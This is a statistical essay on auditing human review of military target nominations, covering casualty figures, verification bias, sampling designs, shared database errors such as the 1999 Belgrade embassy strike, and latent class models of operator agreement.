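### Why civilian deaths don't measure target validity

Civilian deaths are a poor proxy for invalid targets, even though somebody at least counts them. Most of the cases of civilian deaths that the military accepted as credible raise no doubt about the target. In more than half of them, someone had walked or driven into the area after the crew fired the weapon. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed an ISIS car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosives stored there blew up, killing as many as 70 people, many of them from displaced families squatting nearby. The planners had identified the factory correctly but wrongly predicted that no civilians would die.

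An invented example shows how poorly civilian deaths can substitute for a count of invalid targets. Operators A and B each approve 950 of 1,000 nominations. A rejects nominations at random and approves 95 invalid targets, while B approves only 59. Suppose that civilians die in half of the strikes on invalid targets and in a tenth of the strikes on valid ones. Civilians then die in about 133 of the strikes A approved and about 119 of those B approved. A approved 61 percent more invalid targets than B, but only 12 percent more strikes that killed civilians. If B's strikes happened to fall on slightly busier roads or use larger bombs, that could easily hide the difference.

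### US reporting in 2025 and 2026

The latest American civilian casualty figures are much higher than the previous year's, but they provide little information about target identification. *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (Finley, 2026) reports that a Pentagon review found three US airstrikes in Yemen in April 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243. For 2024, the Pentagon had found two civilians killed and two injured in all US operations, according to *US strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians, wounded 243 in 2025* (Dunya News, 2026).

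More than half of the deaths, 80, came from a strike on Ras Isa, a port that Central Command said supplied fuel and income to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls the area. Nobody seems to have mistaken the port for something else. Whether a fuel port was a lawful target and whether the expected harm was excessive are debatable, but acknowledged deaths could rise 76-fold without any change in how well operators tell valid targets from invalid ones. The reviewers again relied on intelligence, imagery and open-source reports and applied the "more likely than not" standard.

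The total also leaves out deaths from US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Much of the controversy over those strikes is directly about target validity, because it concerns whether the people on board were lawful targets.

For a few years the Pentagon was building a programme that might have produced better evidence. Its 2022 *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* provided for a civilian protection centre, staff to assess harm, and red teams to argue against the prevailing view and so help avoid mistaken target identifications. By October 2024 the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the programme's 166 positions, according to CIVIC (2024), a non-profit that works on protecting civilians in conflict.

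Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, months before the war with Iran and the strike on a school in Minab. Finley writes, more mildly, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly slashed the size of an office that works on reducing civilian harm. An undated Department of Defense policy page, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response*, lists both the action plan and the 2023 instruction, and the law has required an annual casualty report to Congress since 2018. It appears that the department must still report casualties but has lost many of the people who assessed them. With fewer assessors, the official record would probably contain fewer misidentifications even if operators were approving as many invalid targets as before.

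### Rejected nominations have no outcome

Even if all of these faults were fixed, and investigators visited every strike site and established beyond doubt whether each target had been valid, they would still know nothing about the nominations the operator rejected, because those have no strike site to visit. This problem is called partial verification. Investigators learn the truth for only some cases, and the decision they want to evaluate determines which ones. Medical researchers face the same problem when only patients who screen positive get a biopsy.

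A perfect investigation would find that 10 percent of operator A's 950 strikes had hit invalid targets, against 6.2 percent of operator B's. The two shares differ by less than four percentage points, even though A can't tell valid targets from invalid ones at all (d′ is 0) and B is fairly good at it (d′ is 2.1). The gap is small because both operators approve nearly everything, so the mix of targets they approve is much like the mix they receive. Investigators would need verified outcomes for about 800 strikes by each operator to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level.

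The comparison also works only if both operators receive equally good nominations. If 6.2 percent of A's nominations were invalid instead of 10 percent, A's random rejections would leave that share unchanged on average, and A's strikes would include the same share of invalid targets as B's.

Investigators also can't work out B's catch rate from B's strikes alone. They know that 59 of the 950 targets struck were invalid, but not how many of the 50 rejected nominations were. If all 50 were valid, B caught none of the invalid nominations and wrongly rejected about 5 percent of the valid ones, which is worse than rejecting nominations at random. If all 50 were invalid, B caught 50 out of 109, or 46 percent, and never rejected a valid target. B's real record, 41 caught out of 100, lies between those extremes, and further work at the strike sites would not reveal it. Investigators would have to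 learn the truth about at least some of the 50 rejected nominations, and could then use statistical methods to estimate the rest from that sample.

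## How much could an audit of sampled decisions recover?

An armed force could estimate an operator's catch rate by having auditors draw a random sample of nominations, find out which were valid, and scale up the results. The results depend on which group of nominations the auditors sample from.

An audit of raw nominations samples them before the operator decides. It estimates the invalid share π, as the sample check reported for Lavender seems to have done, but it doesn't measure the operator's performance. An audit of approved targets estimates how many strikes hit invalid targets. That figure matters most to the people living near the targets, but it depends on the quality of the nominations as well as on the operator. Only an audit of both approved and rejected nominations yields H, F and d′ without other data. A complete audit would find the following for operators A and B, who each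 approve 950 of 1,000 nominations.

| Invalid share among | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| All nominations | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Approved nominations | 95 of 950 (10%) | 59 of 950 (6.2%) |
| Rejected nominations | 5 of 50 (10%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |

A rejects files unread and B reads them well, but the difference is large only in the 50 files that each operator rejected.

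An auditor who knows both π and the invalid share among approvals, q, can calculate the catch rate without checking any rejected nominations, because H = 1 − Aq/π. For operator B, this gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.062/0.10 = 0.41. But small errors in π have a large effect on the result. If auditors check 300 raw nominations and find 30 invalid, the true π could plausibly be between 7 and 14 percent. B's catch rate could then be between 16 and 58 percent, even if q were exact.

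### From two samples to a catch rate

The estimate takes five steps:

1. Separate the operator's decisions into rejections and approvals, and count each pile.
2. Draw a random sample from each pile. The two samples can be of different sizes.
3. Have somebody judge whether each sampled nomination was valid at the time of the decision.
4. Multiply the invalid share in each sample by the size of its pile. This estimates the number of invalid nominations that the operator rejected, I_R, and approved, I_A. Subtracting these from the pile sizes gives the valid ones, V_R and V_A.
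5. Calculate H = I_R/(I_R + I_A) and F = V_R/(V_R + V_A), and from them d′.

Suppose auditors check 10 of operator B's rejections and find 8 invalid nominations, then check 100 approvals and find 6. Scaling up gives 40 invalid nominations among the 50 rejections and 57 among the 950 approvals. H is then 40/97 (0.41), F is 10/903 (0.011), and d′ is about 2.1. The same audit of operator A would typically find 1 invalid nomination in 10 rejections and 10 in 100 approvals, which gives H = F = 0.05 and a d′ of zero.

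Step 4 is easy to forget. Simply pooling B's samples would give 14 invalid nominations, 8 of them rejected, for a catch rate of 57 percent. That is too high because the auditors checked a fifth of the rejections but only about a tenth of the approvals.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction in 1983 for medical tests whose results doctors confirm in only some patients. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that it applies the proportions found among verified patients to the unverified ones. Here, a positive test corresponds to a rejection, and disease to an invalid target.

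Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, apply this weighting to a heart scan given to 2,688 patients. Only 471 of them also had the invasive test that confirms whether an artery is blocked. Among those 471, the scan had detected 195 of the 200 patients with the disease, or 97.5 percent. But doctors had given the invasive test to 30 percent of patients with positive scans and only 3.5 percent of those with negative scans. The weighted estimate was that about 650 patients with positive scans and 144 with negative scans had the disease, which lowered the detection rate to 82 percent. The share of healthy patients whom the scan correctly cleared rose from 14 to 59 percent.

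The correction assumes that, within each pile, the chance of verification does not depend on the truth, which statisticians call "missing at random". Auditors can check rejections more heavily than approvals, and they can favour certain kinds of target if they record the kind and weight for it. But the assumption fails if people choose cases using something they know and didn't record. Even the proportions within each pile can then be wrong, according to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. Arifin and Yusof also fitted the heart data with a model that does not need the assumption, and the estimated catch rate was 71 percent instead of 82.

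Random sampling satisfies the assumption only if the auditors can resolve every case they draw. In a war they probably can't, and the cases they resolve may be unusual. For example, an armed group may publish the names of its dead fighters, which makes it easier to confirm a valid target than to show that a dead man had no connection with the group. Suppose auditors try to check all 950 of operator B's approvals, and resolve 80 percent of the valid ones but only 40 percent of the invalid ones. They would have 713 valid targets, 24 invalid ones and 213 unresolved cases. If they ignored the unresolved cases, they would estimate B's catch rate at about 57 percent, even if they judged every rejection correctly.

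Reporting a range would be more honest. B's catch rate would be 63 percent if all 213 open files were valid and 15 percent if all were invalid. That range is too wide to be much use, but it shows how much the rate depends on the unresolved cases.

### How many checks would it take?

Auditors can tell operator A from operator B by checking ten rejections. On average, the ten will include one invalid target for A and eight for B. If the auditors treat five or more invalid targets as a sign of B, they will mistake either operator for the other less than once in 1,000 audits.

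Approvals are much less informative. Suppose π is known to be exactly 10 percent, so that an operator who rejects at random would leave 10 percent of approvals invalid. If only 6.2 percent of B's approvals are invalid, auditors would need to check about 435 approvals from a long record to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the record held only B's 950 approvals, about 300 would be enough, because that is nearly a third of the record.

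Finding at least one failure takes far fewer checks than measuring how common failures are. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checks on whether staff understand AI-assisted research, calculates that if a quarter of cases fail, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of exposing at least one failure. Operator B's approvals would require about 72 audits for the same chance, but one confirmed invalid strike is compatible with almost any catch rate.

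The ten rejections alone also cannot show whether the operator is sensitive to invalid targets. If 82 percent of everything that reached the operator were invalid, someone who rejected files at random would have the same 82 percent among the rejections. A higher invalid share among rejections than among approvals indicates sensitivity, so the auditors must check some approvals too. They need to check many more approvals to measure the catch rate, as the approximate 95 percent intervals below show. The table assumes that each sample contains about the expected number of invalid targets, and it treats the 1,000 nominations as a sample of the operator's work.

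| Checks | A's d′ (true value 0) | B's d′ (true value 2.1) | B's catch rate (true value 0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rejections, 100 approvals | −1.0 to 1.0 | 1.2 to 2.9 | 0.23 to 0.63 |
| 50 rejections, 100 approvals | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 2.7 | 0.24 to 0.62 |
| 50 rejections, 400 approvals | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1.7 to 2.5 | 0.30 to 0.53 |

Even the smallest of these audits shows that B can tell valid from invalid targets, but it gives no evidence that A can. Checking all 50 rejections hardly narrows the interval for B's catch rate, because most of the uncertainty comes from the six or so invalid targets found in the sample of approvals, each of which represents nearly ten among all the approvals.

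The problem is worse for a good operator. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagine 500 people screened for cancer. Of these, 400 have a normal scan, and 40 of those 400 have a biopsy anyway. The corrected catch rate is 77 percent if those biopsies find two cancers, 87 percent if they find one, and 100 percent if they find none. They also cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected catch rate of 100 percent. One missed case among the verified patients would have cut it to 70 percent.

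Operator C, who approves 950 nominations of which only 9 are invalid, poses the same problem. A sample of 100 approvals would contain no invalid targets about 37 percent of the time, and the estimated catch rate would then be 100 percent. With one invalid target in the sample, the estimate would be 81 percent, and with two, 68 percent. An auditor who finds none should instead report an upper limit on the error rate. By a common rule of thumb, zero errors in n checks means the true rate is probably below 3/n, or 3 percent here. At that limit, as many as 28 of the 950 approvals could be invalid, and the catch rate could be as low as 59 percent.

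Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found this problem when checking a language model that had labelled 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not. When the model called a job remote, it was right about 95 percent of the time, so the usual spot-check of flagged items would have passed it. Yet it had missed 55 percent of the jobs that employers marked as remote, and those misses were among the many advertisements labelled not remote, which few people would think to check. At one stage, a single checked advertisement represented about 300 unread ones.

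Farahat recommends starting with 150 to 300 records drawn from both piles and using the results to decide where to look next. The second round uses Neyman allocation, which assigns more checks to groups that are large or whose errors vary a lot. A group with no errors in the first round still gets some checks, because its true error rate may be above zero. For operator B, a fixed number of checks would best estimate the catch rate if about eight approvals were checked for every rejection. For d′, the best ratio is closer to two to one.

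### Why is it hard to learn the truth about a rejection?

Rejected nominations seem easier to audit than approved ones. There are only 50 for each operator, and the force has not destroyed the targets. The building still stands and the person is probably still alive, so analysts can keep watching, intercept more calls or ask an informant.

But somebody has to order this extra work, and a force at war has little reason to use a drone to watch a target it has decided not to attack. The evidence also goes out of date. If analysts watch a house for a week after the rejection and see no fighters, the fighters may have left the day before they started. If the target is a person suspected of belonging to an armed group, there may be no evidence visible from the air.

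Analysts can also add material to a rejected target's folder and resubmit it, and a different operator may approve it. If the auditors drop such cases from the rejected group, they remove the targets that looked most valid on a second reading, which makes the first operator's rejections look better than they were. It is safer to sample decisions as the operator made them and follow up each one regardless of what happened later.

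Operators also reject nominations for reasons other than doubt about the target. An operator may accept that a house is a command post and still refuse the strike because a family lives next door. Auditors who count that as a wrongful rejection will overestimate F and underestimate d′, because the operator made no mistake about validity. To avoid this error, they would need a log that records the reason for each rejection.

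Finally, the evidence differs between approved and rejected targets. Auditors can search the rubble of an approved target and talk to survivors, but they may have only distant surveillance of a rejected one. If surveillance makes doubtful targets look valid, the audit will undercount the invalid targets among the rejections and so underestimate the catch rate. Ideally, auditors would judge both groups from the same kinds of evidence.

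### Auditors who trust the same records

The calculations so far assume that the auditor is right. The most serious danger is that the auditor repeats the operator's mistake because both rely on the same faulty record.

Suppose half of the 100 invalid nominations sent to operator B rest on such records, for instance an old address that appears in every database. Nothing in these 50 files looks wrong, so B approves them all, and B catches 41 of the other 50. An auditor who consults the same databases will pass the 50 bad addresses as valid and conclude that there were only 50 invalid nominations, of which B caught 41. The apparent catch rate is 82 percent, twice the true 41 percent. The auditor would also count 950 valid nominations, of which B rejected 9, so B would appear identical to operator C, with a d′ of 3.3. The invalid share among approvals would appear to be 0.9 percent instead of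 6.2 percent.

A larger sample doesn't help, because checking all 1,000 files against the same databases would give the same wrong answer with more confidence. In general, if a fraction s of invalid targets rests on shared errors and the operator catches none of those, the apparent catch rate is H/(1 − s), where H is the true catch rate.

An operator who catches one of these invalid targets scores worse than one who misses it. If the operator rejects the file because they happen to know that the address is old, the auditor will score it as a wrongful rejection.

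Mistakes that the auditor makes independently of the operator usually have the opposite effect, lowering the estimate. If the auditor wrongly calls a random 5 percent of valid targets invalid, operator B will appear to have received 145 invalid nominations and caught about 41 of them, a rate of 29 percent. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) derives this underestimate for medical tests, and finds that errors shared between the test and the reference can cause an overestimate instead. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) cites a 1990 analysis by Valenstein, who concluded that highly correlated errors make a test look better than it is. Correcting the estimate therefore requires knowing both the auditor's error rate and how often the auditor and the operator are wrong about the same targets.

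Reviewers shared an error in one well-documented case, the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, told Congress how it happened in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. Officers had its street address but needed coordinates, and one of them estimated the position with a map-reading method meant for finding distant objects on land. The estimate was about 300 metres off and fell on the embassy. Staff then searched several databases for protected buildings nearby, but all of them still placed the embassy at its pre-1996 address, some four miles away. Military reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had already put into the database,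 which Tenet called "a circular process".

A week after the strike, in a message to staff released by the CIA (1999), Tenet had named three organisations whose databases lacked the embassy's correct location. To a reviewer, three databases in agreement might have looked like three confirmations. An audit that used them would have recorded the nomination as valid and its approval as correct. (Out-of-date records also come up in accounts of the Minab school strike.)

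American officials had visited the embassy at its new site, and some intelligence employees knew where it was, but nobody working on the target consulted them. One officer who learned of the nomination by chance remembered that the supply agency was a block away, and called the task force in Naples three days before the strike. His warning did not reach anybody senior enough to stop the strike. The error became public at once because the building was an embassy. If it had been an ordinary office block, a review using the same databases might never have found the mistake.

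Blind review, in which auditors judge each file without knowing what the operator or the software concluded, is the easiest remedy to arrange, though it does not solve this problem. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of clinical AI and its oversight, uses blind review for medical decisions sampled with known probabilities. It combines the ratings of three annotators, who cannot see the labels given by the system or by an AI judge. Farahat found some evidence that blinding matters. When a person deciding which advertised jobs were remote could see the salaries, the answers varied with pay about three times as steeply as when the salaries were hidden. Farahat calls the difference suggestive because there were only 200 advertisements.

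It is difficult to hide the operator's decision completely from an auditor, because an auditor who sees a crater knows that somebody approved the strike. One person could gather the evidence and remove signs of the decision before another judges whether the target was valid. That would stop the auditor from deferring to the operator, but if both read the same wrong address, the auditor will still believe it.

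Checking decisions against independent sources addresses the shared error directly. An independent source is one that could have contradicted the folder, such as a former resident, a property register or a diplomat who has visited the street. A second database that copies its entries from the first is not independent. Tenet's corrective measures included asking other governments where their embassies were.

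Auditors can also wait until after the fighting, when investigators may get access to the site, captured membership lists or prisoners who knew the dead. They would still have to judge what was true on the day of the decision. Waiting improves the evidence, but it comes too late to help the operators who are approving strikes now. Later evidence will also be easier to find for some cases than for others, so some will stay unresolved for reasons related to whether the target was valid.

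Even honest and independent auditors disagree. For *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026), three people read 651 descriptions of grants to American universities and decided, under written rules, which named research as their purpose. All three agreed on 77 percent. The estimated value of research grants shifted by as much as $3.93 billion, 2.7 times the sampling interval, depending on which reader's answers Koomullil used. The estimated catch rate could shift similarly if auditors disagree about whether membership of an armed group is enough to make someone a valid target, and none of the intervals in the table above allow for this.

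### Choosing which decisions to audit

Recent work on AI systems tries to get more from each check by auditing mainly the doubtful decisions. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a system with a cheap test that scores each AI answer and an expensive check, such as review by a human expert. Their algorithm accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the expert the rest, along with a small random share of the answers it would otherwise have accepted or rejected. Without that random share, it could keep accepting bad answers and never get evidence of the mistake.

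The algorithm adjusts its two cut-offs after each expert verdict. The rates of wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection can exceed their separate preset limits only by a margin that shrinks as cases accumulate. On Sudoku puzzles, the algorithm reached 43.1 percent accuracy with 2.87 expert checks per puzzle, compared with 44.2 percent and 5.32 checks when the expert reviewed every step.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, simplify the method and limit one quantity, the share of AI errors that escape audit. Their basic version audits every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold and spot-checks the others with a fixed probability γ. When an audit finds an error, the threshold moves by an amount that depends on a step size η. An error found by a 5 percent spot-check counts 20 times as much as one found where auditing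 was certain, because it stands for about 20 such errors. The share of errors that escape then differs from the chosen level by at most

(1/η + 1/γ)/n

where n is the expected number of errors. This holds however the errors arise and however poor the confidence scores are.

The bound is weak when errors are few. With γ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, its numerator is 30. If 100 nominations are invalid, the share that escapes could exceed its target by 30 percentage points, so with a target of 10 percent, the actual share could be 40 percent. Reducing that margin to one point would take 3,000 invalid nominations. Gibbs and colleagues offer a version for rare errors that limits unaudited errors as a share of all decisions. It works with less data, but a low figure could mean only that few nominations were invalid.

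The method also needs prompt audit results. Gibbs and colleagues allow auditors to work in batches, but this multiplies the 1/γ in the bound by the size of the largest batch, and investigations that take months would produce large batches. With batches of 100 and the same settings, reducing the margin to ten points would take about 20,000 invalid nominations.

These guarantees depend on the auditor's label in different ways. Kiyani and colleagues define an error as a disagreement with the expensive check, so their limits hold even if that check is often wrong, but they limit only disagreement with it. Gibbs and colleagues assume that the auditor is always correct and leave unreliable auditors to future work. Farahat's correction allows for any pattern of mistakes by the AI, as long as the audit finds the truth. If an auditor had used the Belgrade databases, any of these procedures could have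 met its stated target while counting the embassy strike as a correct decision.

Confidence scores may also steer auditors away from shared errors. When several databases repeat the same wrong address, software that treats them as separate sources will probably be more confident in the nomination, and the algorithm will seldom select it for audit. Koomullil found that using a model's predicted errors to choose which texts a person should check cut the error of the estimated total by 42 percent at 100 checks, compared with sampling in proportion to the money involved. But the method did badly when the predictions were poorly calibrated, and its intervals were too narrow unless every text kept some minimum chance of selection. Koomullil also found that three language models all differed from the human reference on 3.8 percent of texts, compared with the 0.2 percent expected if their mistakes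 were independent. Auditors of nominations would likewise need to spot-check some that the software rates as near-certain, using sources that the software did not use.

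## Can agreement between several operators stand in for the truth?

An audit needs somebody to find out whether each sampled nomination was valid. When several people judge the same cases, statisticians can sometimes skip that step by using a latent class model. They treat validity as a hidden category and infer it from the pattern of agreement among the judges. Medical researchers use this method to assess diagnostic tests when no definitive test exists.

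Suppose three operators read the same files separately. If none of them can tell valid targets from invalid ones, one might expect their rejections to coincide only by chance. If they coincide more often, something in the files is prompting the rejections. The model is based on the assumption that the prompt is the target's invalidity.

### Counting the unknowns

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent quantities in the data. Each operator adds two unknowns, H and F, and the stream of nominations adds one, π. The data are the shares of files that show each pattern of decisions. Two operators can produce four patterns (both reject, only the first rejects, only the second rejects, neither rejects). The four shares add up to 1, so only three are free to vary.

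| Design | Unknowns | Observable quantities |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 3 | 1 |
| Two operators | 5 | 3 |
| Three operators | 7 | 7 |
| Four operators | 9 | 15 |
| Two operators, two streams with different invalid shares | 6 | 6 |

The first row has the same problem as approval rates. With a single stream, it takes at least three operators to supply enough data, and a fourth supplies extra data for testing whether the model fits. The method in the last row works only if each operator has the same H and F in both streams.

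### From agreement counts to catch rates

In this invented example, operators J, K and L each judge the same 10,000 nominations, of which 1,000 are invalid. An analyst would see only the second column.

| Who rejected | Nominations | Invalid | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| J, K and L | 249 | 240 | 9 |
| J and K only | 321 | 240 | 81 |
| J and L only | 241 | 160 | 81 |
| K and L only | 141 | 60 | 81 |
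| J only | 889 | 160 | 729 |
| K only | 789 | 60 | 729 |
| L only | 769 | 40 | 729 |
| Nobody | 6,601 | 40 | 6,561 |

The model's central assumption is that, once the truth about a file is fixed, one operator's mistake makes another's no more likely. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, show that the estimates for three tests then follow from the two-way and three-way associations between results. For J, K and L the calculation goes like this:

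1. Find each operator's rejection rate. J rejected 17 percent, K 15 percent and L 14 percent.
2. Find how far each pair's joint rejections exceed chance. J and K both rejected 570 files, or 0.057 of the total, and unrelated decisions would have given 0.17 × 0.15 = 0.0255. The excess is 0.0315. For J and L it is 0.0252, and for K and L it is 0.0180. Under the model, the excess for J and K equals π(1 − π)(H_J − F_J)(H_K − F_K).
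3. Multiply the two excesses that involve J and divide by the third. K and L cancel out, leaving π(1 − π)(H_J − F_J)² = 0.0315 × 0.0252/0.0180 = 0.0441.
4. Find the three-way association, t. This is the share of files that all three rejected, minus each operator's rejection rate times the share rejected by the other two, plus twice the product of the three rejection rates. Here t = 0.01008. Squaring t and dividing by the product of the three excesses gives 7.11, which under the model equals 1/[π(1 − π)] − 4. So π(1 − π) = 0.09, and π is either 0.10 or 0.90.
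5. Take π = 0.10. Then H_J − F_J = √(0.0441/0.09) = 0.70. J's rejection rate equals F_J + π(H_J − F_J), so F_J = 0.17 − 0.07 = 0.10 and H_J = 0.80.

The same steps give K a catch rate of 0.60 and L one of 0.50, both with F = 0.10. The values of d′ are about 2.1 for J, 1.5 for K and 1.3 for L. Nobody has investigated any of the targets to get these estimates.

The rejected solution, π = 0.90, fits the counts equally well, but it would mean that the operators reject 80, 60 and 50 percent of valid targets and only 10 percent of invalid ones. Agreement sorts the files into two groups but doesn't show which group is invalid, so the analyst has to assume that the operators do better than chance.

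For larger problems, analysts usually use the method in Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. One of its first uses was to analyse five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery. The algorithm starts with a guess at the truth, such as the majority vote, and calculates each person's error rates as if the guess were right. It then uses those rates to estimate how likely each case is to belong to each category, recalculates the error rates, and repeats until they stop changing much. With J, K and L, the majority vote would put the catch rates at 85, 75 and 66 percent, which is too high because each operator's own answer counts towards the vote. Further rounds bring the estimates down towards 80, 60 and 50 percent.

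The example uses exact expected counts, and real data are much noisier. Walter and Irwig apply the model to three radiologists who each read the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three found nothing in 1,513 men and thickening in 34, and they disagreed about the other 145. The model estimated that 5.4 percent of the men, about 90, had the condition and that the radiologists caught 77, 64 and 75 percent of cases. The standard errors were 11, 17 and 12 percentage points, so the first radiologist's catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 98 percent. Estimates from operators' decisions would be just as imprecise if the records contained so few invalid targets.

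### Two operators and two streams

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates with only two judges by adding a second stream of cases. If the judges' error rates are the same in both streams, the second stream adds three observable quantities but only one unknown, its share of invalid cases.

They compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7 percent of the first group and 71.7 percent of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4 percent of cases and the Tine test 3.1 percent. The researchers whose study supplied the sanatorium data had also reported results for 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. Among those patients, the Mantoux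 test missed 3.0 percent and the Tine test 3.3 percent. The model's estimates were close to these rates even though it did not use the culture results. But the 362 patients may overlap with the sanatorium group, and the comparison covered only missed cases, not false alarms.

A military might use nominations from two programs, or from before and after a change in the software's threshold. But the two streams could contain different kinds of invalid targets, such as old addresses in one and mistaken identities in the other, and an operator may find one kind easier to spot. Operators who notice more invalid nominations arriving may also start rejecting more readily. In either case H or F changes between streams, which leaves more unknowns than equations.

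*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) discusses an application closer to target review. Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair analyzed 411 American burglary and car-theft trials from the 1950s in which researchers had recorded both the jury's verdict and the judge's own view. The two crimes served as the two streams. The model estimated that juries acquitted 19 percent of guilty defendants and that judges would have convicted no innocent ones. The second estimate is almost worthless because its standard error was 40 percentage points.

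### Graded answers and missing answer keys

In 2002 the psychologist Lawrence DeCarlo published a latent class version of signal detection theory, which he later applied to people grading essays. As in the ordinary theory, each judge has a d′ and a criterion, but the analyst doesn't know which cases contain the signal. When operators can only approve or reject, d′ and the criterion are just another way of expressing H and F, so a model of three operators still has seven unknowns.

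The bell curves help when operators give graded answers, such as "approve", "unsure" or "reject". Each operator then has one d′ and two criteria, so two operators have seven unknowns, counting π, against eight observable quantities. Without the bell curves, there would be nine unknowns. Two operators might therefore be enough in principle, but only if the curves have the shape the theory assumes, which is doubtful here. Three operators would be safer, with 10 unknowns against 26 quantities.

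Anthropologists have a similar problem when they question people about an unfamiliar culture. Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, estimate how competent each informant is and what the right answers are. They report that the method accurately reconstructed the key to a 40-question general-knowledge test from the answers of 41 students.

This adds a verdict on each question that gives better informants more weight. In the simplest version, an informant knows the answer with probability D and otherwise guesses, and their vote has a weight of ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)]. One informant with D = 0.9 has a weight of 2.94 and outvotes two with D = 0.5, who have 1.10 each. Likewise, when K and L reject a file that J approves, the majority says the target is invalid, but 81 of those 141 targets are valid.

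The quick way of estimating D would be a serious mistake in target review. It takes M, the share of questions on which two people agree, and sets the product of their competences at 2M − 1. This assumes that people who don't know the answer guess "yes" and "no" equally often. Two operators who each reject a random 5 percent of files, without reading any, would agree on 90.5 percent of them, and the formula would give each a competence of 0.9. Batchelder and Romney's general model avoids this by giving each informant a separate hit rate and false-alarm rate. *An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model to Account for Cognitive Processes* (Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder, 2014) uses a later family of models that covers guessing biases and question difficulty.

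A deeper difference is that anthropologists often want the answers the group shares. If everyone in a village says a plant is a remedy for fever, that is the correct account of the village's beliefs, whether or not the plant works. Everyone in a strike cell may believe a house is a command post, but if they are wrong, the target is invalid.

### When operators make the same mistakes

Operators usually see the same screen, records and machine score. The eight counts for J, K and L would be the same in two other situations.

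In the first case, 2,000 of the 10,000 nominations are invalid. Half of them look suspicious, and the operators reject these at the rates above. The other half rest on a wrong entry that every database repeats. They look like valid nominations, so each operator rejects only 10 percent of them.

In the second, the software puts an amber mark on 1,000 files because someone entered their coordinates in an old format. The mark is unrelated to whether a target is valid, but the operators take it as a warning. J rejects 80 percent of the marked files, K 60 percent and L 50 percent, and each rejects 10 percent of the unmarked files.

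| | The model is right | Half the invalid files look valid | Operators react to the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid nominations | 1,000 | 2,000 | Any number |
| J's H and F | 0.80 and 0.10 | 0.45 and 0.10 | 0.17 and 0.17 |
| J's d′ | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| K's d′ | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| L's d′ | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0 |

No statistical test can distinguish between these columns, because the data are identical. Adding more files, or a fourth operator who looked at the same screen, would not help. The model correctly separates the files that make operators suspicious from those that don't, but we can't tell from the counts whether the suspicious files are the invalid targets.

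Researchers have seen the same problem in real data where they could look up the truth. Spencer describes a survey in which 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade. The latent class model estimated that the first question missed 2 percent of those who had, but the university's records showed that it missed 26 percent. Presumably, graduates who had forgotten a bad grade or preferred not to mention it gave the same wrong answer each time. In another case, the model estimated that three hearing tests missed between 10 and 24 percent of impairments, but they actually missed between 25 and 38 percent.

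The errors in the second and third columns of the table also make the operators look better than they are. Spencer, building on a 1988 result by John Uebersax, gives conditions under which this always happens. The main condition is that the judges' decisions depend on the truth only through the category the model has found. The true catch rate is then no higher than the estimate, and the true wrongful rejection rate is no lower. Under those conditions, a precise low estimate of d′ would be good evidence that review works badly, but a high estimate would not show that it works well. The conditions can fail when cases vary in strength. In a later study of 271 trials, the model estimated that judges would have convicted 37 percent of innocent defendants, and Spencer could not rule out that this estimate was too high.

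The judge and jury in each trial heard the same evidence, so a model based on their agreement may estimate who was guilty on that evidence, which can differ from who committed the crime. Similarly, agreement among operators may show only which targets look invalid based on the file.

### Can better models or better data fix this?

Statisticians have tried adding terms for dependence between judges. Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, name two common versions. The Gaussian random effects model gives each case a hidden quantity that can shift all the judges' decisions in the same direction. The finite mixture model allows for some cases so clear that everyone judges them correctly. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add each item's difficulty to the Dawid–Skene model, for data that many people have labelled.

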